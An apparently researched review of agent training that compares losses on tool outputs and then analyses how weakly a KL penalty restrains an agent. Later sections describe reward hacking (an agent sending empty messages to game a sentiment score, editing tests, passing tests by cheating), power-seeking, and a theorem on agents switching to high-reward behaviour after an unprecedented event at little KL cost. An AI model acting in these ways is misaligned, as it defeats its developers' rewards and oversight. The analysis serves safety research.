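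The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 50,000 terminal transcripts from runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, a total of 0.71 billion tokens. The loss was

loss = −(Σ log p over action tokens + λ × Σ log p over observation tokens) / (A + λO)

where A and O are the numbers of action and observation tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives the usual action-only training. Setting it to 1 gives every token equal weight, a method the paper calls ActObs. Both versions of each model read the same text in the same number of steps, so only the mask differed.

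The team then used teacher forcing to score tool outputs in 300 held-out transcripts. The action-only model had higher cross-entropy than the starting model across most of each output. The ActObs model had lower cross-entropy than the starting model, both on the fixed header and on shell prompts, error lines and other text. Training with about 0.3 billion tokens of tool output as context did not preserve the action-only model's ability to predict such text.

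Cross-entropy can rise without a model losing knowledge. Fine-tuning on one expert's actions tends to make a model more confident, and if that confidence spreads to tool outputs, the loss rises even where the model still ranks the possible outputs correctly. Rescaling the action-only model's probabilities on observation tokens with a single temperature would test this. If the loss then returned to its starting level, overconfidence would explain the increase.

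### What the gradients explain

To study how the two versions diverged, Zhang and colleagues saved checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, they computed the gradient of the loss on actions and the gradient of the loss on observations, using the same 256 held-out transcripts.

The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It started at 0.83, so at first a step that improved the prediction of actions also improved the prediction of outputs. It fell to the level of measurement noise within the first 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps.

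The ratio of the observation gradient's length to the action gradient's length stayed near 0.5 under ActObs but rose to about 41 under action-only training. According to the paper, the action gradient shrank as the model fitted the actions, while the observation gradient stayed large because nothing was reducing it.

Gradients at right angles explain why action-only training stopped improving the predictions, but not why it made them worse. For a small step along the action gradient,

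change in observation loss / change in action loss = length ratio × cosine

If the cosine is exactly zero, the observation loss does not change. But suppose it is −0.02, which is hard to tell from zero. For every unit that the action loss falls, the observation loss then rises by 0.82 if the ratio is 41, but by only 0.01 if the ratio is 0.5. A slight conflict between the two objectives could therefore raise the observation loss substantially under action-only training and hardly at all under ActObs. This is one possible explanation, but the published measurements are too coarse to confirm it.

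### Results after reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuned models then went through the same 135 steps of GRPO, with no loss computed on observations. The table gives scores in percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | pass@1 before GRPO | pass@16 before GRPO | pass@1 after GRPO | pass@16 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | actions | 4.5 | 16.9 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
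| Qwen3-4B | actions and observations | 4.4 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | actions | 9.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | actions and observations | 7.9 | 22.5 | 11.0 | 27.0 |

Training on observations improved the 4B model's results after GRPO at every number of attempts. For the 8B model, it lowered pass@1 by 1.3 points and raised pass@16 by 3.4, from 21 tasks solved at least once to 24. Both differences are a little under two standard errors, which don't include variation between training runs.

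The clearest gain was on a different benchmark, aider-polyglot, which has 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages. After GRPO, the 4B model trained on observations solved 13.9% of the tasks on a single attempt and the action-only model solved 9.7%, a gap of more than four standard errors. Before GRPO, the action-only model had been slightly ahead.

The git task used as an example throughout is one of five that only the 8B ActObs model solved after GRPO, while the action-only model solved two others. Every version of the agent found the lost commit with `git reflog`, but the runs differed after that. One successful ActObs run tried and failed to cherry-pick and patch the commit, then restored the content another way. Two action-only runs merged the work but then lost their progress, partly by mishandling git's pager, which shows long output one screen at a time. We would expect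 this if the ActObs model interpreted the terminal's responses better, but a few runs on one task are only anecdotal evidence.

In the 8B model, increasing the weight on observations, λ, from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1 raised pass@8 after GRPO from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, but lowered pass@1 from 12.3% to 11.0%. The ActObs model also kept more entropy in the later parts of its commands, such as arguments and file paths. Extra randomness alone doesn't explain its lead, because raising the action-only model's sampling temperature to match the ActObs model's entropy changed the scores by at most 0.7 points.

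It is less certain that better prediction of outputs caused the gains. In one control, the team paired actions with observations from other transcripts, which cut pass@1 after fine-tuning from 7.9% to 3.7%. In another, they replaced the observations with unrelated production logs, and pass@1 stayed at 7.9%. But they did not report results for either control after GRPO, when the benefit of ActObs appears. If the model trained on unrelated logs did as well as ActObs after GRPO, knowledge of what commands do could not explain the gains.

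### Reinforcement learning without an observation loss

Reinforcement learning on actions alone seems to do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Shrivastava and colleagues found that GRPO barely changed cross-entropy on their 2,168 terminal transcripts with each of three starting models.

Lu and colleagues did see a decline in ALFWorld. GRPO raised their 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the true next observation from 1.81 to 1.98, or from 0.59 to 0.68 nats per token. The model also picked the true observation from eight options less often, in 22% of cases instead of 28%. With 256 cases, this drop could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the rise in perplexity. The drop in accuracy also suggests that the problem is not only overconfidence, which would not by itself change which option the model ranks first.

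No experiment explains why the two results differ. Lu and colleagues used a much smaller model and a game with a few fixed templates. Both teams used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶. Only Lu and colleagues used a KL penalty, so the lack of one can't have caused the decline.

Supervised fine-tuning may have had a larger effect than GRPO for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues used a peak learning rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, and every action token contributed to the loss. In GRPO, groups of attempts that all fail contribute nothing, so there is less training signal to disturb the model's other abilities.

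### ECHO adds the outputs to the loss

Shrivastava and colleagues' method, ECHO, leaves the GRPO loss on actions as it is and adds a separate prediction loss:

total loss = GRPO loss on action tokens + λ × average of (−log p) over terminal-output tokens

The second term isn't weighted by the advantage, as an unmasked policy loss would be, so the model learns to predict the real output whether the run succeeded or failed. The outputs come from the agent's own runs, and the model already computes their probabilities when it processes the transcript, so the term adds little compute. The loss leaves out the harness's format warnings, which the model soon memorises.

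Of the prediction-loss weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.2, those between 0.01 and 0.05 worked best. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into runs whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. The collapse was presumably an indirect effect of the shared parameters, because the prediction loss's gradient treats the commands as fixed and so doesn't reward the agent for choosing predictable ones.

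With a weight of 0.05, ECHO greatly improved prediction of terminal output. The table gives cross-entropy on runs by the larger Qwen3-32B, in nats per token, before and after 500 training steps.

| Task set | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| val100 (similar to the training tasks) | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| ITD (less familiar) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
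| TBLite (less familiar) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The agents also solved more tasks. On val100, the 8B model reached 63.7%, compared with 54.9% for GRPO alone. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, pass@1 rose from 2.70% to 5.17% for the 8B model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for the 14B model. The paper describes this as a doubling, which for the 8B model means 23 successful attempts out of 445 instead of 12. The paper puts the standard error of these scores at about 1.5 points, so only the 14B model's gain is clearly more than noise.

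A third starting model had already been fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert demonstrations in a terminal. ECHO raised its Terminal-Bench score only from 7.64% to 7.87%. Zhang and colleagues also tried ECHO, with the same weight, on their fine-tuned models. For the action-only 8B model, ECHO gave a lower pass@1 than plain GRPO (9.6% versus 12.3%) but a higher pass@16 (25.8% versus 23.6%). For the 4B model, the differences were negligible. These results suggest that ECHO helps most when a model has not yet been trained on terminal transcripts, and that part of its benefit comes from making the model familiar with how a terminal session works. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest something similar.

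A further experiment gives better evidence that learning to predict outputs can improve actions. Starting from their best 8B model, Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the reward and trained for up to 100 more steps on terminal output alone, so the training gave no signal about which actions were good. Success rose by 3.8 points on val100, 5.2 on ITD and 10.0 on a set of Python scripting tasks, but fell by 3.9 on TBLite. The team reports the best checkpoint for each set, which inflates the gains somewhat. For every set except val100, they also had to discard runs with malformed tool calls.

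### PaW and its noise-tolerant loss

Lu and colleagues' method, PaW, also adds a prediction loss to reinforcement learning, but not ordinary cross-entropy. For an observation of n tokens, where p is the probability of each real token, the loss is

(1/n) × Σ (1 − p), counting only tokens with p ≤ 0.2

PaW's loss is meant to stop random text from dominating the training. Cross-entropy pushes up the real token's score with strength 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, while PaW's loss does so with strength p(1 − p).

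| Probability of the real token | Push from cross-entropy | Push from PaW's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² (part of a random product identifier) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 (not counted) |

Cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to the tokens that the model assigns the lowest probability, which in the online store WebShop are mostly product identifiers. PaW's loss gives these tokens almost no weight. It also stops training on tokens once their probability is above 20%, to avoid memorising the details of one observation.

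However, this loss treats an informative surprise the same way as a random string. If a model gives a merge conflict a probability of 2% and the conflict happens, the gradient from the first word of the error message is about a fiftieth of what it would be with cross-entropy. That may matter little in WebShop, where very few of the least likely tokens carried important information, but unexpected errors are some of the most useful text in a terminal.

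PaW trains on the 75% of steps where the agent's action was most uncertain. It multiplies the loss by 1 minus the ratio of the agent's average reward to the maximum reward, so the weight is close to 1 early in training and falls as the agent improves. The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
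| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with cross-entropy instead | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| PaW with observations paired with the wrong actions | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8 | 60.8 |

PaW also lowered perplexity on ALFWorld observations to 1.38 and raised accuracy on the eight-option test to 42%.

The agent did worse with ordinary cross-entropy than with GRPO alone. Lu and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy overfits noisy tokens. But their weight on the cross-entropy loss starts near 1, about twenty times the weight in ECHO, which uses cross-entropy successfully. PaW's loss also has a smaller gradient on every token, noisy or not, so it may have worked because it was weaker. Testing cross-entropy with a weight of 0.05 in the same environments would distinguish between the two explanations.

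The control with mismatched pairs is more informative because it measures task success after reinforcement learning. It shows that most of PaW's gain depends on learning what each action does. However, Che and colleagues found nearly equal success in ALFWorld whether they trained on true or mismatched observations. They used a larger model and a separate training stage, so the importance of correct pairing may depend on the set-up.

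### The contrary result in midtraining

Singhal and colleagues found that a model did much worse on SWE-bench Verified when its midtraining loss included tool outputs. They midtrained an early checkpoint of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for 100 billion tokens, once with the tool outputs in agent transcripts masked from the loss and once with them included, then gave both versions the same SFT. The version trained with masking solved 37.8% of the problems on a single attempt and 53.0% within three, compared with 27.5% and 41.6% for the version trained without it.

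Each figure comes from one training run, but the 10.3-point gap is too large to be noise. It is larger than any gain that training on observations produced on a Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench task set. This is also the only one of these experiments that started from a model without post-training, so it matters a lot for judging base models.

The team suggests that tool outputs are long and noisy, and that predicting them may take capacity away from learning the agent's actions, but they did not test this. They also did not report how well either version predicted tool outputs. Nor did they report how a model without midtraining scored after the same early SFT recipe, so it is unclear whether the unmasked transcripts were harmful or just less useful than the masked ones.

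| Source | Stage | Source of the runs | Weight on observation tokens | Amount of training | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | supervised fine-tuning | a stronger model | same as actions | 0.71 billion tokens | GRPO on actions |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | reinforcement learning | the agent itself | 0.05 | 500 steps | none |
| Lu and colleagues | reinforcement learning | the agent itself | near 1 at first, then falling | at least 150 steps | none |
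| Singhal and colleagues | midtraining | other models | presumably same as actions | about 10 billion tokens of transcripts | SFT on actions |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues' 8B model also did worse when trained on observations, by 1.3 points at pass@1 and 2.2 at pass@16. Training on observations helped only after GRPO, and Singhal and colleagues did not report reinforcement learning on their unmasked model. Such training may lower performance at first and still help after reinforcement learning, although ten points would be a large deficit to overcome.

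### Which explanations have experiments behind them?

The weight on observations is the best-tested factor. ECHO failed at high weights, and in supervised fine-tuning, raising the weight λ from 0 to 2 lowered the 8B model's pass@4 from 18.2% to 14.6% before GRPO. Equal weighting could therefore partly explain the NVIDIA result. An obvious next experiment is a midtraining run with a weight of about 0.05.

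The order of training also matters. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on observations first and then on actions alone, with the same total amount of observation training as ActObs. After GRPO, the 8B model's pass@16 was 23.6%, the same as with no observation training. NVIDIA used a similar order, with midtraining on both actions and observations followed by SFT on actions. Action-only training probably erodes what the earlier stage taught, but the paper doesn't report the observation loss for this control. Erosion would also explain only why the benefit disappeared, not why NVIDIA's model ended up ten points worse.

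A simpler explanation is that adding observations to the loss reduces the share that comes from actions. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, setting λ to 1 nearly halves that share. But in the NVIDIA mix, transcripts are only a tenth of the data. If half of the transcript tokens are observations, unmasking the observations adds about 5% to the number of trained tokens, which is too little to explain the result.

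The observations don't have to come from the agent's own runs, since Zhang and colleagues got gains from another model's transcripts, but no study compares the two sources with everything else held constant. Shrivastava and colleagues had larger Terminal-Bench gains in their bigger model and suggest the smaller model's limited capacity as a reason. This explanation is conjecture, and Zhang and colleagues saw a clearer benefit in their smaller model, which is some evidence against it.

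### How much knowledge was there to lose?

The starting models already encoded a good deal of information about tools. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured how useful that information is. At each step in ALFWorld, an agent proposed four actions, a simulator predicted the result of each, and a second model trained to estimate the chance of success chose among the predicted results.

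| How the agent chose its action | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among the four proposals | 56.9% |
| Results predicted by untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7% |
| Results predicted by the same model after training on the game | 66.4% |
| Real results | 70.4% |

The untrained simulator provided about half the benefit of the trained one. The trained simulator exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Training can therefore teach the simulator almost all the rules of an environment, but its hidden contents stay mostly unpredictable. Gao and colleagues train the simulator as a separate set of added weights, so learning to predict observations can't interfere with learning to act.

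The ECHO results put rough limits on how much a model still has to learn about terminals. Training removed 76% of Qwen3-8B's loss on familiar tasks, but only about 30%, or 0.10 to 0.14 nats per token, on the two less familiar sets. Some of that smaller reduction must come from learning the harness's layout, so general knowledge of how shells behave probably accounts for less than 0.14 nats per token of the improvement. The rest of the gain on familiar tasks more likely comes from learning recurring file names, task types and similar details.

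Only the figures from Lu and colleagues allow a direct comparison of what a model forgot and what it could learn. GRPO alone raised the loss by 0.09 nats, while GRPO with PaW lowered it by 0.27. At least in that small game, the model had more to learn about the environment than it forgot through training on actions.

These figures probably understate how much a raw base model could lose. Apart from NVIDIA's checkpoint, the starting models had apparently all been post-trained, probably on actions alone, before anyone measured them. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on actions alone and scoring the same tool outputs at every checkpoint would show the full decline. Training the final checkpoint on outputs for a few steps would then show whether the knowledge was gone or only suppressed, because a model that still has it should recover much faster than one that has to relearn it.

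## How far does a KL penalty to the reference model restrain an agent?

With a KL penalty to a reference model, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from the reference model. How much this restrains an agent depends on β, on how much reward is at stake, and on what the reference model predicts in the situations the agent reaches.

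### The best policy under the penalty

For a response x, the policy that maximises this objective is

policy(x) = reference(x) × exp(reward(x) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for the reward and put the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ optimum)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and the policy equals the optimum.

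Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as a prior, exp(reward / β) as evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which they consider a flaw even when the reward is perfect. With the penalty, responses that score equally keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. A response with zero prior probability stays at zero, but language models give almost every sequence some probability, so the prior mostly means that unlikely behaviours need a higher reward to become likely, not that they are impossible.

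*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole trajectory. The proof assumes the policy can choose any distribution over trajectories, but a real agent controls only its own actions. Suppose one command earns a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 0.5. At β = 0.1, applying the formula to whole trajectories favours the first command by 74 to 1, partly by making the reward of 1 more likely, which the agent can't do. The best policy the agent can carry out uses each command's average reward, so it treats the two alike.

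A simpler choice shows how much the reference model matters. An agent can issue one of two commands, and the second earns one more unit of reward than the first. The table gives the probability that the optimal policy issues the second command.

| Reference probability of the second command | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | above 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | above 99.9% |
| one in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

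At β = 1, the probability of the second command rises from 10% to 23% with an informed reference model, and from 50% to 73% with a flat one. At β = 0.1, the informed reference makes almost no difference, because moving nearly all the probability to the second command adds a KL penalty of only 0.23 units of reward (2.3 nats times β) and raises the expected reward by 0.9.

With a KL penalty of weight β, a command that earns more reward than another gains log-odds over it equal to the reward difference divided by β, in nats. The lower-reward command stays more likely only if the reference model favours it by more than that. For example, suppose the reference model favours it by 9 to 1, which is 2.2 nats, and the reward difference is 1. It stays more likely at β = 1, where the other command gains 1 nat, but not at β = 0.1, where the other command gains 10.

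### Priors and retargetable training

This formula supports an argument for trusting pretrained models as a safeguard. A base model has learned from human text and gives low probability to most extreme behaviour. On this view, a penalised agent should look for reward among fairly ordinary actions, even if the reward is badly chosen.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a concept that helps to state when this works. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing its settings, for example by swapping the rewards of two outcomes, can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can go left and die or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. Three different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and survival is best in four of them. A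 procedure that always picks the highest reward is therefore retargetable from death to survival, but a "stubborn" one that goes left whatever the rewards is not.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that retargetable procedures choose from the larger set of outcomes under most permutations of their settings. They consider this a safety risk because staying alive and keeping options open usually make more outcomes reachable. But developers don't choose rewards by randomly permuting them, so the share of permutations isn't the probability that a particular agent will seek power. They also note that a trained network may not pursue its reward at all.

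In the two-command example, training at β = 1 with the 10% reference favours the first command whichever command earns the extra reward. Its probability is 96% if it earns the reward itself and 77% if the second command does. With a flat reference, or with β below about 0.46, swapping the rewards swaps the favoured command. A prior can therefore make training less retargetable, but only where its log-odds for the command it prefers exceed the reward difference divided by β.

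An agent can reach states where the reference model has no useful preference. If a new tool offers two unfamiliar options, the reference model may split its probability evenly between them, and the reward then decides which one the agent learns to choose. The reference model can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar options, in which case the KL penalty still restrains the agent, but by holding it to an arbitrary habit rather than a safe one.

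### Cohen and colleagues' theorem

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make a stronger version of this reply in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They consider a reference model that imitates trusted people by ideal Bayesian prediction. The model uses every computable hypothesis about how those people act, each with a prior weight of 2^(−length of its program in bits).

For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first transcript dated 2040, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. No past data can distinguish the two. The second hypothesis needs a longer program only because it adds instructions for recognising the event and maximising the reward. If these instructions take 30 bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the first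 one's weight, so an agent can switch to the high-reward actions after the event with a total KL divergence of about 30 bits, or 21 nats.

The theorem says that once such an event occurs, there is a policy with nearly the highest achievable value whose total divergence from the imitator is less than a constant times

K(reward) + K(event) + K(value target) + d

Each K is the length of the shortest program that describes the item in brackets. The third K also depends on the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The term d is a fixed amount of code. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the people behaved or on how long the agent continues afterwards.

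More training data helps only because it uses up simple events, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate, they compare something unprecedented in the most recent month of one's life with something unprecedented in the second month. The recent event would take longer to describe, but not by much.

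Training on text makes KL(people ‖ model) small, and the penalty limits KL(agent ‖ model), but neither limits KL(agent ‖ people). Suppose people never run a destructive command, and the model gives it a 1% probability but otherwise matches them. KL(people ‖ model) is then only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, yet KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes runs a command that people never do.

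The theorem shows that a bad policy can satisfy the constraint, but not that training would find it. Real language models are also not mixtures over all programs, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem applies most directly to a very capable agent whose reference model is a very careful imitator, and is weaker evidence about current models.

### An experiment with a fixed KL budget

To test part of the argument, the team trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from Mistral, played the student and also served as the reference model. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design limited its total KL divergence from the reference model to at most 10 or 20 nats.

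The agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, because once both sides had been silent a few times, more silence was likely under the base model.

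Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained base model's to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. A budget of 10 nats roughly allows the agent to concentrate on behaviour with a prior probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the base model probably overestimates how common such silence is.

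The experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot within a small KL budget. It doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events, since a conversation with a teacher is familiar and silence would be simple even if it didn't maximise the reward. A more likely explanation for the result is that language models tend to continue any pattern in their context. This matters for agents because their transcripts are repetitive. If an agent once edits a failing test instead of the code, the reference model may assign a much higher probability to a second such edit, which would lower the penalty for it.

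Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people, keeping the agent close to this model restrains it at least as much as keeping it close to those people. But nobody knows how to compute this model efficiently, and in an unfamiliar environment the agent might ask for help constantly.

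### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can also fail because of how errors in the reward are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true usefulness and error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that large errors are extremely rare, loosening the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

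The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of an outcome's rarity, so how well it restrains an agent depends on how quickly large reward errors become rare. Suppose an agent puts 1% of its probability on the responses with the largest reward errors, which the reference model produces once in 10¹² attempts. The KL divergence is then only about 0.22 nats. If the reference model's chance of an error above M is 1/M², those responses have errors above a million, and the average reward rises by at least 10,000. The average reward rises by only about 0.3 if the chance is e^(−M).

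Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may have heavy tails, since these are common in other fields. Coding agents usually get a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, as in the terminal tasks of Shrivastava and colleagues. A bounded reward can't have heavy-tailed errors, so the extreme result doesn't apply. The risk is greater when the reward is a measured quantity such as profit or program speed. For example, a broken timer could report a millionfold speedup.

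A bounded reward doesn't make the KL penalty effective. A run that passes the tests by cheating earns the same reward as a real solution, so the penalty favours whichever the reference model is more likely to produce. That can be cheating if it is easier to find by chance.

### What changes in a long transcript

The KL divergence of a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each action token, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both models and cancel. Small differences at each token can therefore add up to a large total over a long run. The following invented example has 20,000 action tokens and a maximum reward of 1.

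| Difference from the reference model | Total nats | Cost at β = 0.1 | Cost at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different wording, 0.01 nats at every token | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| One command with a reference probability of 1 in 22,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

At β = 0.1, the penalty for the harmless change in wording is twenty times the largest possible reward, so the agent can hardly learn anything that changes its style. Lowering β to 0.001 makes learning possible, but the penalty for the single unusual command is then almost zero, even if that command deletes a database or disables a test. No single value of β penalizes the command heavily and the change in wording lightly.

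Cohen and colleagues had a related problem even with conversations of 256 tokens. With a fixed penalty per token, either the high reward from a strategy outweighed the penalty or the penalty stopped the agent from learning, so they used a budget instead.

A fixed total budget can also work less well in longer conversations. When they lengthened the conversations but kept the total budget the same, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as before and the 20-nat agent sent them more often, although the average divergence per token was lower. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence. The per-token average would be especially misleading in the example above, where the unusual command raises it by only 0.0005 nats.

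Longer transcripts also make the theorem's one-time KL increase easier to hide. Even if the instructions for the switch took 300 bits, they would add 208 nats, about as much as the slight change in wording. The argument for trusting the prior also gets weaker, because an agent's own actions take it into new states. At each turn, the reference model is conditioned on a history that the trained agent wrote, so it can assign high probability to the next bad step given the earlier ones.

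The result on heavy tails changes least. The largest possible error can grow with the length of the run if the agent collects reward throughout, but not if it gets a single pass or fail at the end.

### Do current recipes use the penalty?

Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty. Shrivastava and colleagues left it out of their main runs, Singhal and colleagues left it out of their reinforcement learning check, and Zou and colleagues also train without it. Lu and colleagues keep the penalty in their household game, as do Jin and colleagues for their search agents. Su and colleagues include a KL term in their objective.

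| Recipe | KL penalty | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | none in the main runs | post-trained Qwen3 models, one of them also fine-tuned on terminal demonstrations |
| Singhal and colleagues | none | checkpoints after SFT on agent transcripts |
| Jin and colleagues | β = 0.001 | Qwen2.5 base models |
| Lu and colleagues | yes | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |

This sample is too small to show what most developers do, but it shows that some agents are trained without a KL penalty, and that the penalty can be very weak where one exists. At β = 0.001, one unit of reward offsets a preference of 1,000 nats in the reference model. Over a run with 10,000 action tokens, that averages 0.1 nats per token.

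The reference model is usually the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts, as Korbak and colleagues describe. If Jin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues followed this practice, Jin's group used a raw base model as the reference and Lu's group used a general assistant, neither of them fine-tuned on agent transcripts.

The choice matters because a raw base model often formats transcripts poorly. If it starts a valid tool call only half the time, an agent that always starts one incurs a KL divergence of 0.69 nats per turn, or 35 nats over 50 turns. This is more than the whole KL budget in the teacher experiment, and all of it goes to correct formatting. The actual divergence would probably be lower, since the model can imitate earlier calls in the transcript.

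When the reference model is a checkpoint fine-tuned on transcripts, the KL penalty for formatting is small, so a developer can use a higher β. But the checkpoint also picks up the habits of the agents that produced those transcripts. Suppose a base model gives editing the tests a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point, and fine-tuning on another model's runs raises this to 1 in 50. The KL divergence from always editing the tests at that point falls from 6.9 to 3.9 nats. Removing runs that took shortcuts, as Singhal and colleagues do in their midtraining data, would therefore also make a better reference model.

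### The pull of the starting point

Even without a penalty, an agent starts from a pretrained model, and this limits how far it moves. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a limited number of steps keep the weights near their starting values. Singhal and colleagues trained two models without a penalty, and after 20 steps both were within a point of their starting scores on SWE-bench Verified. But a 20-step run is too short to show much about longer training. Shrivastava and colleagues trained an 8B model for 500 steps without a penalty, and its success rate on familiar tasks rose by about 21 points.

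The starting checkpoint also affects how far an agent moves from it during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on both observations and actions ended up closer to their starting checkpoint after GRPO than models fine-tuned on actions alone.

An explicit KL penalty may do less to keep a model close to its reference than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that adding a penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, models trained with a penalty get more of the measured reward than models stopped early, but no more of the true reward. This evidence concerns models trained on human preferences, so it may not apply to long agent runs.

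The same work points out that PPO already contains a form of step-by-step KL regularisation. But like the clipping described earlier, this limits how far each update moves the policy from the previous one, not how far the policy can eventually move from the reference model.

The most important implicit restraint is that an agent can learn only from actions it tries. If the batch size of 16 in Shrivastava and colleagues' training means 16 tasks with 16 attempts each, 500 steps produce 128,000 runs. A command with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each run would then probably never appear, so its reward would have no effect. By comparison, the optimal policy under an explicit penalty with β = 0.1 would use the command in 2.2% of runs. For very rare actions, limited sampling can therefore restrain an agent more than the penalty does.

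This restraint lasts only until the agent finds the command. If the command earns an extra unit of reward and there is no penalty, training can then keep raising its probability towards 100%. Training may also bring the agent to the command gradually, if it first rewards more common actions that lead to situations where the command is likely. An explicit penalty still applies after the agent finds the command, but its strength depends on β and on how unlikely the command is under the reference model.

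A developer could measure both kinds of restraint by training the same agent with β at 0, 0.001 and 0.1, once with the base model as the reference and once with a checkpoint fine-tuned on transcripts. Recording the divergence for each command, rather than averaging it over the run, would show whether the penalty prevents consequential actions or mostly discourages changes in wording.
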